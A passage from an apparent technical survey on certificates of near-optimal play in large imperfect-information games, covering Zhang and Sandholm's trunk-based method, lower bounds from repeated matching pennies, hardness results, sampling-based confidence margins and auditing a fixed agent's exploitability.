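| Search game | 234,705 | 13,682 (5.8%) | 5,526 (2.4%) |
| Perfect-information Goofspiel, 4 ranks | 2,229 | 275 (12.3%) | 141 (6.3%) |
| Perfect-information Goofspiel, 5 ranks | 55,731 | 2,593 (4.7%) | 763 (1.4%) |
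| Perfect-information Goofspiel, 6 ranks | 2,006,323 | 21,948 (1.1%) | 4,438 (0.2%) |
| Goofspiel, 4 ranks | 2,229 | 614 (27.5%) | 294 (13.2%) |
| Goofspiel, 5 ranks | 55,731 | 11,415 (20.5%) | 8,518 (15.3%) |
| Goofspiel, 6 ranks | 2,006,323 | 266,756 (13.3%) | 171,343 (8.5%) |
| Random Goofspiel, 3 ranks | 1,066 | 309 (29.0%) | 214 (20.1%) |
| Random Goofspiel, 4 ranks | 68,245 | 16,416 (24.1%) | 11,992 (17.6%) |
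| Random Goofspiel, 5 ranks | 8,530,656 | 1,854,858 (21.7%) | 1,388,172 (16.3%) |
| Leduc poker, 5 ranks | 197,736 | 26,306 (13.3%) | 12,923 (6.5%) |
| Leduc poker, 9 ranks | 1,181,512 | 137,662 (11.7%) | 51,533 (4.4%) |
| Leduc poker, 13 ranks | 3,578,472 | 337,312 (9.4%) | 105,769 (3.0%) |

With perfect information, the trimmed certificate has about 3√N nodes in all three sizes, which fits the theory closely. Hiding the bids makes the six-rank certificate almost 40 times as large, though the game tree has the same number of nodes.

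With chance added, the certificate's share of the tree shrinks much less as the game grows. Random Goofspiel with five ranks is 125 times as large as with four, and its trimmed certificate is 116 times as large. At that rate, a certificate for a much larger version would still take up a substantial part of the tree. The share falls more in Leduc poker, where going from 5 ranks to 13 makes the game 18 times as large and the trimmed certificate 8 times as large.

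The Leduc percentages depend on how the game's size is measured, because with unlimited raises the game is infinite. Zhang and Sandholm measured it as if 12 consecutive raises were the maximum, and a higher cap would have made the percentages smaller. More impressively, their algorithm proved its strategies optimal for the unlimited game without exploring any position with more than 12 consecutive raises. An ordinary solver would need someone to choose a cap first, and its solution would not show that the strategies were still optimal without the cap.

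The largest finite game in the table has 8.5 million nodes, few enough to solve in full, although the paper's title refers to "very large games". The algorithm also had the exact chance probabilities and could expand any position. So the experiments are good evidence that exact certificates can be small in games with hidden information, but weak evidence about games the size of no-limit hold'em.

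Work on the double-oracle algorithm also suggests that equilibria with small support are common enough to be useful. *An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* reports large savings in running time on games with a small-support equilibrium, in tests based on patrolling, board games and card games.

### Are small certificates worth having?

The NeurIPS reviewers of Zhang and Sandholm's paper liked the idea but were less sure of its use. One said that finding a small certificate sounded much harder than solving the game, and asked what it would be good for. Another expected a new idea to interest fewer people if it came with a proof that it was hard to apply in general. The meta-review says that the paper has more negative results than positive ones, which was a major point of discussion, and that the authors' response largely cleared up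 the question of value.

The first doubt seems right for a game small enough to solve in full. Certificates are for games where that is impossible, and infinite Leduc poker is a small but real example. Zhang and Sandholm prove that finding the smallest certificate, or even one within a certain logarithmic factor of the smallest, is intractable if P ≠ NP. But a user only needs a certificate that is small enough, and the algorithm found one in most of its tests.

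A reviewer also asked whether some property of a game could guarantee a small certificate in advance. D partly answers this, as does the number of private hands in a game where all actions are public. Neither explains the results on Goofspiel and Leduc poker, where the only way to learn the certificate's size was to run the algorithm.

One reviewer, commenting on the method's originality, compared it to alpha-beta search and to column generation, which solves a large optimisation problem by starting with a few variables and adding more as needed. The method does resemble both, but its payoff bounds let it stop without examining the rest of the game.

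The same reviewer correctly objected that the algorithm has no useful guarantee on its running time. It must eventually stop in a finite game, but Zhang and Sandholm prove that when an algorithm can learn about a game only by expanding positions, the time it needs can be exponential in the size of the smallest certificate, so even a small certificate may take far too long to find.

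## Why do some games have no small certificate?

Small certificates exist for games with perfect information and no chance, and for games in which each player makes one hidden choice. Zhang and Sandholm found a simple counterexample showing that games with many moves, some of them hidden, do not always have small certificates, even if the games are uniform, alternating and without chance.

### Repeated matching pennies

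The agent and the opponent play T rounds of matching pennies. The agent earns 1/T for each round in which the coins match and nothing otherwise, so its total is between 0 and 1. After each round the opponent sees the agent's choice, but the agent never sees the opponent's.

A game lasts 2T moves with two options at each move, so the tree has N = 2^(2T) leaves, or about 1.1 trillion for T = 20. Either player can win half the rounds on average by choosing each move with a fair coin toss, so v = 1/2. An agent with an exploitability of 0.01 therefore wins 49% of the rounds on average against a best response.

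When a game has a single hidden choice, an agent can replace fully random play with a short random list of options. Suppose it tries this here by memorising 1,000 random sequences of 20 coins and picking one before each game. An opponent who knows the list can cross out sequences as the game goes on. If the remaining sequences split evenly between heads and tails for the next round, the opponent wins that round only half the time, but can then cross out half of those sequences. If they split unevenly, the opponent wins more than half the time. After about ten rounds, usually only one or two sequences are left, and the opponent wins nearly every round from then on.

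Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, made this trade-off exact. They add up the opponent's lead (rounds won minus rounds lost) and the number of bits it has learned, where halving the list counts as one bit, and show that the sum grows by at least 1 a round on average. A list of k sequences has only log₂ k bits to give away, so the opponent finishes at least T − log₂ k rounds ahead. With payoffs scaled as above, this means

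exploitability ≥ ½ · (1 − log₂ k / T)

For 1,000 sequences and 20 rounds, the bound is 0.25. To lower the bound to 0.01, the agent would need about 795,000 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences.

### Near-optimal play is nearly random

An agent need not use a list with equal probabilities, so the general argument measures randomness by entropy. A coin that lands heads with probability p has an entropy of

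h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a coin that always lands the same way. The entropy of a sequence of coins is the sum of the entropies of the individual coins, each averaged over what came before it. The agent's sequence can have at most T bits.

Now let q be the probability of the less likely side in some round, given the agent's earlier moves. The opponent has seen those moves, so it can work out which side is more likely and play against it. The agent then wins the round with probability q. Because h(q) ≥ 2q whenever q is at most 1/2, the entropy of the agent's sequence is at least twice the number of rounds that it expects to win against a best response. An agent with exploitability of at most ε wins at least T(1/2 − ε) of them, so

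entropy of the agent's sequence ≥ T(1 − 2ε)

For T = 20 and ε = 0.01, the agent needs 19.6 of the 20 possible bits.

Other games besides matching pennies also need this much randomness. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) proves a similar result for every repeated two-player zero-sum game in which playing a single round optimally requires random play. If a player uses a constant fraction less entropy than optimal play needs, some opponent can gain a constant amount per round, however many rounds there are.

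These results, like the definition of exploitability, allow the opponent unlimited computing power. Most programs get their coin tosses from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long sequence. An agent with a fresh 128-bit seed for each game of 1,000 rounds has at most 128 bits of entropy, so its exploitability is formally at least 0.436, close to the maximum of 0.5. An opponent would have to work out the seed to exploit the agent this much. Budinich and Fortnow show that, for players limited to polynomial time, approximate equilibria with far fewer random bits than rounds exist if and only if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography assumes that they exist. An audit that treats the generator's output as truly random therefore relies on a cryptographic assumption, though a fairly safe one.

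### Why the trunk must be large

Suppose a trunk of this game comes with an ε-certificate. Its upper value β*(y) cannot be below v = 1/2, so its lower value α*(x) must be at least 1/2 − ε. Consider what happens when the agent plays x against an opponent who tosses fair coins. The agent wins half of the explored rounds on average. If play arrives at an unexplored leaf with r rounds left, the lower bound credits the agent with nothing for those rounds. Its pessimistic payoff is then

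1/2 − (average of r) / 2T

This must be at least 1/2 − ε, so on average no more than 2εT rounds may remain unexplored.

A small trunk could still meet this condition if play stayed in a small part of the tree. But the agent plays almost randomly and this opponent plays completely randomly, so play spreads over most of the tree and often leaves a small trunk early.

To turn this into a number, Zhang and Sandholm assume that the trunk has fewer than N^(1−16ε)/4 leaves and look at the level of the tree where 16εT rounds remain. The trunk can contain at most a quarter of the positions there. They then argue that the agent gives at least half of its possible sequences up to that level a probability no lower than fair coins would. If so, play passes through an unexplored position at that level more than a quarter of the time, which leaves more than 4εT rounds undecided on average. That is too many,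 so they conclude that every ε-certificate has at least

N^(1−16ε) / 4 leaves.

The claim about half of the sequences is wrong as stated. Suppose T = 20 and an agent always plays heads in the first two rounds, then tosses a fair coin in each later round. This agent never plays three quarters of the sequences. It still wins 9 rounds on average against a best response, so its exploitability is 0.05, which is within the range the claim is meant to cover.

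The theorem itself survives, because counting bits gives a stronger bound without that claim:

1. When the agent plays x against fair coins, the complete record of a game has at least T(1 − 2ε) bits from the agent and T bits from the opponent. (Outside the trunk, the agent can play anything, and its exploitability is still at most ε.)
2. Someone who knows which leaf of the trunk play reached is missing only the unexplored rounds. Each of these has at most 2 bits, one per player, and there are at most 2εT such rounds on average, so at most 4εT bits are missing.
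3. The leaf therefore accounts for at least 2T − 2εT − 4εT = 2T(1 − 3ε) bits. A random choice among M leaves has at most log₂ M bits, so the trunk has at least 2^(2T(1−3ε)) = N^(1−3ε) leaves.

There is also an easy way to build a certificate: let both players toss fair coins and cut off the last r rounds. The gap is then r/T, so a tolerance of ε allows about εT rounds to go, which leaves about N^(1−ε) leaves. The smallest certificate is somewhere between these two sizes. For T = 20, the figures are:

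| ε | Published lower bound | Lower bound from counting bits | Certificate made by cutting off last rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.3 × 10⁹ | 4.8 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 × 10¹² (nothing cut) |
| 0.05 | 64 | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | 2.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 1/16 | less than 1 | 6.1 × 10⁹ | 2.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.1 | less than 1 | 2.7 × 10⁸ | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.25 | less than 1 | 1,024 | 1.1 × 10⁹ |

At ε = 0.01, the published bound implies that a certificate must contain at least 0.3% of the tree, and counting bits raises this to 44%. At ε = 1/16, the published bound is useless because it doesn't rule out a tiny certificate showing that the agent wins at least 43.75% of the rounds. The bit-counting bound does rule this out, and it remains informative until ε reaches 1/3.

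Raising the tolerance ε from 0.01 to 0.25 makes the certificate in the last column a thousand times smaller. But this only lowers the exponent, so the size still grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With 100 rounds and ε = 0.1, every certificate has more than 10⁴² leaves. This settles the original question, because if a small certificate is defined by any fixed exponent c below 1, the lower bound eventually exceeds that size whenever ε is below (1 − c)/3.

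### Who sees what

Almost all of the certificate's size comes from the agent, which sees less than the opponent. The opponent has a vast number of pure strategies, since its move can depend on everything the agent has done, but it can play nearly optimally by mixing very few of them. The agent sees nothing during the game, so it has only 2^T sequences to choose from, and the opponent's mixture has to do well against each of these. By Hoeffding's inequality, about T ln 2 / (2ε²) randomly drawn strategies are enough. For T = 20 and ε = 0.01, that is about 69,000. The agent cannot rely on a small random sample in the same way, because the opponent watches it play and adapts. The bound on the trunk therefore uses only the agent's half of the gap, which matters for an auditor whose agent is already fixed.

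The entropy argument works only if the agent can't see the result of each round. If it could, it could play heads every time until it had lost εT more rounds than it had won, and toss fair coins from then on. No opponent could hold it below 1/2 − ε/2. Over many rounds, an opponent who tosses fair coins would almost never put it that far behind, so the agent would use hardly any randomness against such an opponent. But this doesn't provide a small certificate. Zhang and Sandholm point out that a strategy of this kind still reaches a very large number of leaves, because an opponent can deliberately make the agent start tossing coins.

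### Finding the smallest certificate

The smallest certificate is hard to find even for someone who has the whole game tree. Zhang and Sandholm prove this by turning set cover, a well-known hard problem, into a game.

In set cover, we have n elements and m sets that together contain all of them, and the task is to choose as few sets as possible that still do. The game goes as follows:

1. The opponent either leaves, which pays the agent 1/(2m), or stays.
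2. If the opponent stays, the agent secretly chooses one of the m sets.
3. The agent then has m opportunities in a row to resign for a payoff of 0. No sensible agent would, but these moves make each of the m branches long.
4. The opponent names an element. The agent earns 1 if its set contains that element and 0 otherwise.

An agent that picks a set at random earns at least 1/m if the opponent stays, because at least one set contains the named element. The opponent does better by leaving, so v = 1/(2m). A certificate has to explore some of the agent's sets to show that staying is a mistake.

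For example, let the elements be 1 to 6 and the sets {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {3, 6}. If the trunk explores only the first two sets, an agent that picks between them at random earns 1/2 whichever element the opponent names. The opponent loses only 1/10 by leaving, and the certificate is exact. A trunk that explores the last three sets also works, but is larger. If the trunk explores only {1, 2, 3} and {1, 4}, the opponent can name 5. The agent then earns nothing in the explored branches, and the lower bounds on its payoff in the others are 0, so α*(x) = 0 and the gap is at least 1/10.

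For any ε below 1/(2m), a trunk supports a certificate only if the sets it explores cover every element. Its size is roughly proportional to the number of sets explored because of the padding in step 3. An algorithm for finding small certificates would therefore also find small set covers. *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* (Dinur and Steurer, 2013) shows that getting within a factor of (1 − δ) ln n of the smallest cover is NP-hard for every δ > 0. So if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a certain logarithmic factor of the smallest certificate.

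This obstacle is much milder than the one in the pennies game. For a million elements, ln n is about 14, and a certificate 14 times larger than necessary may still be usable. The proof also works only if ε shrinks as the game grows. At ε = 0.01 it covers only games with fewer than 50 sets, so it does not show how hard the problem is at a fixed tolerance. Someone with the whole tree can also compute exploitability directly in polynomial time, and would want a small certificate mainly to convince someone else who did not want to repeat the calculation. Hidden information makes the problem hard, since with perfect information a variant of alpha-beta search finds the smallest certificate in linear time.

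### A short proof that is not a certificate

The rules of repeated pennies allow a short proof, by induction on k, that tossing fair coins is optimal. An agent who does so earns k/(2T) on average from the last k rounds, whatever the opponent does and whatever has happened before. This is trivial for k = 0. For larger k, the agent's next coin matches the opponent's with probability 1/2, whichever side the opponent chose, which adds 1/(2T) to the average payoff. The claim for k − 1 covers the remaining rounds. Setting k = T gives 1/2, which is the game value, so the agent's exploitability is zero. The length of this proof does not depend on the number of rounds, while an exact certificate would have to include the entire tree.

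A trunk cannot express this argument. The bounds at an unexplored leaf must hold however the players continue, and with k rounds left the remaining payoff can be anything from 0 to k/T. The agent will earn half of k/T on average, but only because of how it plays, and a trunk cannot include the agent's play in positions it leaves out. The lower bound of N^(1−3ε) therefore applies to proofs written as trunks, and doesn't show that the agent's exploitability is hard to establish by other means.

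The induction also works for imperfect coins. If the agent's probability of heads is always within δ of 1/2, whatever it has played so far, it wins each round with probability at least 1/2 − δ, and its exploitability is at most δ. To use this bound, an auditor must know that the rounds repeat and that the agent's coins are nearly fair after every possible history. Playing the game cannot establish that the rounds repeat, since nineteen identical rounds do not guarantee a twentieth. Near-fairness is obvious from the code of a program that ignores its history, but far from obvious for a neural network.

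For 20 rounds, the auditor could compute exactly what the agent earns against a best response. The agent has 1,048,575 information sets, one for each sequence of its own earlier moves. For each one, the auditor multiplies the probability of reaching it by the probability of the less likely side, then adds up the products and divides by T. This takes about a million rows instead of a trillion leaves, because the auditor knows that the opponent's earlier moves don't affect what follows. A trunk has to treat positions that differ only in those moves as separate.

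At 100 rounds there are about 10³⁰ information sets, so the auditor would need a proof about the network itself. Researchers have begun to develop such proofs for simpler properties. *Evaluating Explanations*, a paper on how to judge explanations of neural networks' inner workings, describes an approach in which a program takes a network's weights and an explanation of how it works, and returns a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried this on one-layer transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. A better understanding of the mechanism led to shorter proofs. The main obstacle was that small errors with no discernible pattern added up, and a proof about a game-playing agent would presumably face the same problem over a long game. It would also have to cover every opponent, whereas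 these proofs concern average accuracy on a known distribution of inputs.

Some methods for solving games already exploit repetition. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) deals with games in which, as in repeated pennies, one player sees everything except the other's current move. The method keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value for each belief the less informed player might hold about the state of the game, however that belief arose. Repeated pennies has only one state, so one pair of bounds would be enough (the method assumes that later rounds count for less, but this changes little). However, these bounds are for optimal play. If a fixed agent's choices depend on its own past moves, the state has to include whatever the agent remembers, and the number of states could grow quickly. Zhang and Sandholm use repetition in a more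 limited way in their 2021 paper, where an auditor who knows that two chance nodes have the same probabilities can pool the samples from both.

No format is likely to give short proofs for every game with a short description. In a Boolean game, each player secretly sets some true-or-false variables, and a logical formula determines who wins. A formula with 200 variables fits on a page but gives the game 2²⁰⁰ possible outcomes. *DValue for Boolean games is EXP-complete* (Ianovski, 2014) proves that deciding whether the value of such a game is at least a given number is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time (EXP). If every true statement of this kind had a short proof that was quick to check, the problem would be in NP, and NP would equal EXP, which few computer scientists believe. The result concerns exact values, so short proofs of approximate values may still exist.

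## Can a certificate be built from playthroughs alone?

Growing a trunk is fairly easy when a program expands any position on request and supplies the exact chance probabilities, as in the 2020 experiments. Most simulators do neither. Zhang and Sandholm proved in 2020 how many samples are enough to estimate the probabilities, but their theorem covers only a trunk chosen before sampling starts. An algorithm that keeps adding to its trunk would in principle have to discard its samples and draw new ones after every addition.

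Zhang and Sandholm's 2021 method avoids this and needs only playthroughs, during which the simulator also gives the legal moves and payoff bounds at every position reached. After any number of games t, the method is meant to give a pair of strategies and a bound on the pair's equilibrium gap that is correct with high probability.

### One game, one larger trunk

The trunk starts as a single unexplored leaf, the root. Each round has four steps:

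1. Choose a strategy for each player. Any rule will do, including one that depends on earlier games.
2. Play one game with these strategies.
3. Add the positions on the path of play to the trunk, with all the moves available at each. Moves that nobody took lead to unexplored leaves, which get the simulator's bounds.
4. At each chance node, use the frequencies seen so far as estimates of the probabilities, and widen the payoff bounds by a margin to allow for sampling error.

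Zhang and Sandholm call the resulting series of trunks a confidence sequence. The margin at a chance node h depends on

ρ(h) = √[ (|A_h| ln 2 + ln(t² · C · n)) / (2 t_h) ]

where |A_h| is the number of possible outcomes at h, t_h the number of visits to h, t the number of games played, C the number of chance nodes in the trunk and n the number of players. The method multiplies ρ(h) by the range of payoffs still possible after h. It subtracts the result from the lower bound at h and adds it to the upper bound.

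For example, suppose a two-player game has 100 chance nodes in its trunk, and one of them, which has two outcomes, was reached in 1,000 of 10,000 games. The numerator is 1.4 + 23.7 = 25.1, so ρ(h) = √(25.1/2,000) = 0.112, a margin of about 11% of the payoff range in each direction. Halving the margin would take slightly more than four times as many visits. If the node instead dealt one of 1,326 poker hands, the first term would be 919, and the same number of visits would give a margin of 69%.

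The number of outcomes matters this much because the players' later strategies determine what each outcome is worth, and the margin has to be large enough for all of those strategies. The proof therefore applies Hoeffding's inequality to every assignment of either the lowest or the highest possible payoff to each outcome, since the error is largest in one of these cases. There are 2^|A_h| such assignments, which produces the term |A_h| ln 2. The other term divides the remaining risk among the chance nodes and players, and makes the risk shrink as t grows.

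By the correctness theorem, the widened bounds after t games hold for every pair of strategies at once with probability at least 1 − 2/t². When they hold, any gap calculated from the trunk is a valid bound for the real game. After 10,000 games, the chance of an error is at most 1 in 50 million. An auditor who wants to be free to stop at any later point has to add up the risks for all later values of t, which total about 1 in 5,000.

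The published proof has a small gap. It applies Hoeffding's inequality as if the number of visits to h were fixed in advance, but the algorithm may stop visiting h because of the samples it drew there, so an unlucky run of samples is more likely to be the last. Samples also influence which chance nodes enter the trunk. Replacing t² with t⁴ in the formula is more than enough to fix both problems, and Zhang and Sandholm note that a higher power of t is allowed. In the example, this raises the margin from 11% to 15%.

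### When a rough estimate is enough

Suppose the opponent can either end the game with a payoff of 0 or toss a coin that pays the agent 1 or −1. The agent wins the toss 60% of the time, so tossing gives it 0.2 on average. A good opponent ends the game, so v = 0. The auditor can learn the coin's bias only from playthroughs.

If the observed frequency is also 60%, the estimated payoff after 100 tosses is 0.2 with a margin of 0.48. The lower bound is therefore −0.28, and pairing the agent with an opponent who always ends the game gives a gap of 0.28. After about 770 tosses, the margin has fallen to 0.2, so the lower bound and the gap are both zero. The auditor still knows the coin's bias only roughly, but well enough to show that tossing the coin is a mistake.

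With a fair coin the gap would never reach zero. After 10,000 tosses it would still be about 0.06.

Close calls like this limit every method. Zhang and Sandholm consider a single player who chooses between a certain payoff of 1/2 and a gamble that pays 1 or 0, with a chance of winning either slightly above or slightly below 1/2. Suppose a method's probability of being wrong must be at most 1/t, for example. If the difference from 1/2 is of order √(ln t / t), then t tries of the gamble are not enough to tell which option is better with that confidence, and a wrong choice lowers the expected payoff by about that difference. The method must therefore leave a gap of at least that order in such cases. For 10,000 games, this is about 0.03, up to a constant factor.

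This limit is due entirely to chance. A game without chance moves has no sampling error, and enough playthroughs can produce an exact certificate.

### Why the cost depends on the trunk

Zhang and Sandholm also prove an upper limit on how long their method takes. In the version that solves the trunk exactly after each game, the gap is never larger than the difference between the upper and lower bounds for the strategies it plays next, so they only need to limit the sum of these differences over all games.

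A chance node contributes twice its margin at each visit. On the k-th visit that is proportional to 1/√k, so the total over T visits grows only as √T. A new position can also contribute up to the full payoff range the first time the algorithm explores it. For payoffs between 0 and 1, dividing the total by T gives

expected smallest gap so far ≤ 2C · √(2M/T) + N/T

where N is the number of nodes in the trunk after T games and M is the top of the fraction in the formula for ρ(h).

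This worst-case formula is very pessimistic. With 100 two-outcome chance nodes, its value falls below 0.1 only after about 370 million games, partly because it allows for every chance node coming up in every game. If each game passes through only one of the 100, a more careful sum replaces C with √C, and 2.9 million games are enough. The algorithm can issue a guarantee without the formula, because it calculates the gap from the trunk it actually has. In the experiments, that gap was usually much smaller than the worst case.

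The formula leaves out the rest of the game because the simulator's payoff bounds already cover it, so the method can work even in an infinite game. By contrast, Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimisation (MCCFR), a standard way of learning from sampled games, has a worst-case guarantee that depends on the whole game. According to Zhang and Sandholm, this guarantee provides no useful information until the running time exceeds the number of sequences of observations and actions that the players can have.

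Depending only on the trunk is less of an advantage if the trunk has to be enormous. As long as most playthroughs reach new positions, N grows as fast as T and N/T does not shrink. The trunk must be enormous in repeated matching pennies, where every certificate for 20 rounds and ε = 0.01 has at least 4.8 × 10¹¹ leaves. Each playthrough has 40 moves and can add at most 40 leaves to the trunk, so a certificate would take at least 12 billion playthroughs. None of these are needed to reduce sampling error, because the game has no chance moves.

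*Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2022) shows that learning an ε-approximate equilibrium from play takes on the order of (XA + YB)/ε² playthroughs in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors, where the two players have X and Y information sets with A and B actions at each. No method can do better on every game. So a method whose number of playthroughs depends on the trunk can need fewer only on favourable games. Its advantage is that it can detect a favourable game from the data, while a worst-case formula gives the same number for every game of the same size.

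### Two ways of choosing the strategies

The correctness theorem holds for any way of choosing strategies, but a poor choice would waste games on positions that don't affect the gap. Like the 2020 algorithm, the first of the two 2021 algorithms solves the pessimistic and optimistic games for the current trunk, now with the margins included, and follows the optimistic pair. In the coin example, the optimistic opponent keeps tossing the coin until the lower bound on the agent's payoff reaches 0, then ends the game. For a single player choosing among gambles, the algorithm is essentially UCB1, a method that always tries the option with the highest upper confidence bound.

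Solving two games exactly after every playthrough is slow and may be impossible for a large trunk. The second algorithm instead uses regret minimisers, such as counterfactual regret minimisation. A regret minimiser is a learning rule that adjusts a strategy after every round so that, in the long run, it does about as well on average as the best fixed strategy. After each playthrough, each player's regret minimiser receives the optimistic payoffs of that player's options against the other player's current strategy. Newly added positions start with no accumulated regret, so extending the trunk doesn't disturb earlier learning. Two passes through the trunk then give a valid bound on the gap for the players' average strategies.

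This takes less computation per game, but a convergence rate is harder to guarantee. The margin at a chance node grows slowly with t while the node goes unvisited, so the upper bound for a neglected option can rise again, and the simple bound on the gap may not shrink at a rate of 1/√t. Zhang and Sandholm get that rate by calculating a second bound from the payoffs the learners received in each round and reporting the smaller of the two. But the second bound is trivial until the number of games is around the square of the number of nodes in the trunk, or about 3 billion games for a trunk of 54,421 nodes. Their experiments use only the simple bound, and they leave open whether there is a cleaner solution.

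One shortcut is to update the learners with the payoffs from the sampled games, without any margins. The strategies still improve because these payoffs, though noisy, are correct on average. However, Zhang and Sandholm warn that the provable gap may stop shrinking.

Suppose a player has two gambles that pay 1 or 0, with averages of 0.4 and 0.6. The learner tries the worse gamble 100 times and then abandons it for good. If the observed averages match the true ones, the gaps are:

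| Games played | True gap of the average strategy | Upper bound for the worse gamble | Provable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

The learner was right to abandon the worse gamble, but 100 tries are not enough to prove it at the confidence required after a million games. With the margins included, the rising upper bound would lead the learner to try the gamble again. If the chance probabilities are known exactly, no margins are needed and this problem does not occur.

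### Results on Goofspiel and Leduc poker

Zhang and Sandholm tested both algorithms on two small games, Goofspiel with four prizes in random order (54,421 nodes) and Leduc poker with 13 ranks and limited betting (166,366 nodes). The exact-solver version recomputed its strategies after every 100 games. The regret version used a form of MCCFR that learns from one playthrough at a time. For comparison, they ran ordinary MCCFR on the fully expanded tree, which produces strategies but no useful certificate.

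Every version of the method proved a non-trivial gap after fewer games than the tree has nodes. In the long run, all the algorithms converged at a rate of roughly 1/√t, as the theory predicts.

"Non-trivial" here means only that the provable gap is smaller than the full range of payoffs, which is 20 points in this Goofspiel game and 26 in Leduc poker. A proof that the gap is at most 15 points would count as non-trivial but would be of little use to an auditor.

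Comparing the number of playthroughs with the number of nodes also understates how much the method explores, because each playthrough visits many nodes. Four-prize Goofspiel has 24³ = 13,824 possible finished games, each passing through 12 nodes. The 54,421 playthroughs are almost four times as many, enough in principle to cover the whole tree. The experiments confirm that the method works from playthroughs alone, but they give little indication of how well it would work in a game too large to explore fully.

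In all but one of the versions tested, the algorithm also knew that the players' actions don't affect the chance probabilities. In Goofspiel, it knew that earlier prizes don't affect them either. It could therefore pool samples from different chance nodes. For example, the third prize can come up at 1,728 different nodes, so 54,421 games spread evenly would give each node about 31 visits, and the margin at each would be about 71% of the remaining payoff range. Pooling the samples for each round would reduce the margin to 1.5%. The version without this knowledge still reached a non-trivial guarantee in both games.

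### Later work

Some later research uses better statistics, and some improves the strategies learned from sampled games, but none of the work below gives a tighter certificate for an unknown game tree.

The closest certificate is in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026). The paper starts with a pool of attacker strategies and a pool of defender strategies, and running a simulator is the only way to find out how two strategies do against each other. The certificate assumes that any unsimulated pair would give a deviating player the maximum payoff, much like the upper bound at an unexplored leaf. Its margin for sampling error holds at all times simultaneously, even when earlier results influence what the simulator runs next, so it doesn't have the gap in the 2021 proof.

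Lanier and colleagues also count the pairs that matter, using the same reasoning as the support rule. In one test game with 21 strategies a side, the equilibrium used two from each pool and 80 of the 441 pairs mattered. In another, a game about allocating soldiers to battlefields, it used twelve from each and 360 pairs mattered. For the first game, with noise equal to 10% of the payoff range and 95% confidence, their formula requires this many simulated games:

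| Allowance for sampling error | Simulated games |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1,280 |
| 0.10 | 8,080 |
| 0.05 | 32,640 |

These numbers are encouragingly small, but the guarantee covers only opponents in the pool. A newly trained opponent might do much better, so the certificate is not an upper bound on exploitability in the full game.

Better statistics could also make the 2021 margins smaller. The margin is a share of the whole payoff range, even if the outcomes of a chance node barely affect the result. Zhang and Sandholm left open how to take advantage of such cases without making the trunk hard to solve. Some confidence bounds tighten when samples vary little. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang use bounds of this type, among others, to detect an opponent's habits by monitoring how often the opponent takes each of 30 kinds of action. The chance of ever raising a false alarm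 about any of them is at most 5%. However, their certificate still needs the full game tree.

Other researchers have studied how much easier some games are to learn than the worst case. *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games* (2023) calls the subject under-explored. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) shows that an existing algorithm learns faster from noisy payoffs when the best options are clearly better than the rest, but leaves extensive-form games for future work. In *On the Power of Perturbation under Sampling in Solving Extensive-Form Games*, Masaka, Sakamoto and colleagues (2025) study algorithms that learn these games from one playthrough at a time. They find that slightly altering the payoffs makes the final strategies more stable and less exploitable, but this does not extend what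 a user could prove about those strategies in an unknown game.

### What the method takes for granted

Playing from the start is a much weaker requirement than expanding any position, but the 2021 method still needs a good deal more than a record of wins and losses:

- It needs correct payoff bounds at every position, and samples cannot supply them. After 10,000 games, there is a 90% chance that an outcome with a probability of 1 in 100,000 has never occurred, and that outcome could be disastrous. If payoffs have no limit, Zhang and Sandholm call the task hopeless, because a branch that nobody has seen could have an infinite expected payoff.
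- It needs to see the full history of each game, including hidden cards and hidden moves. Otherwise it cannot tell which node the game reached or count the outcomes at a chance node. Ordinary poker records often fail this test because players who fold do not show their cards.
- It needs a complete list of legal moves at each position, including those nobody has tried, and a list of possible outcomes at each chance node. It also has to know which positions a player cannot tell apart. If it assumes that the opponent sees less than they really do, it may miss the most damaging strategy and give a false guarantee.
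- The chance probabilities must stay the same from one game to the next. An update to the simulator could make all the earlier frequencies useless.
- It controls both players. Before every game, it chooses the agent's strategy as well as the opponent's, and it uses this freedom to steer play towards positions where the bounds are still wide. An auditor whose agent is already trained can choose only the opponent's strategy.

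## Do the limits hold when the agent's strategy is already fixed?

Zhang and Sandholm's algorithms can choose strategies that keep the trunk small, but an auditor has to take the agent's strategy x as it is, even if x spreads play over the whole tree. However, the auditor has less to prove, because an ordinary certificate bounds the exploitability of both players and in an audit only the agent's matters.

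### Certifying one player

With x fixed, the agent's moves count as chance moves and only the opponent has choices to make. A one-sided certificate is a trunk in which

α*(x) ≥ v − ε

As before, α*(x) is what the agent earns against the most damaging opponent if every unexplored leaf is worth its lower bound. The agent then earns at least v − ε against every opponent in the full game, for the same reason that ordinary certificates are valid. The upper bounds and the opponent's strategy y no longer matter.

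The trunk-growing algorithm becomes simpler too. Starting from the root, the auditor repeats these steps:

1. Calculate the opponent's best response y to x in the current trunk, using the lower bounds as payoffs.
2. Stop if α*(x) ≥ v − ε.
3. Otherwise, expand the unexplored leaves that x and y reach with positive probability.

Each round calculates one best response instead of solving two games. Milec and colleagues use the same shortcut in a search program that faces a fixed opponent, replacing an iterative solver with one backward pass through the tree. The difference in computing time can be large. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang needed 6.6 seconds to compute a new strategy for Leduc poker and 3 milliseconds to calculate what a best response would win against it.

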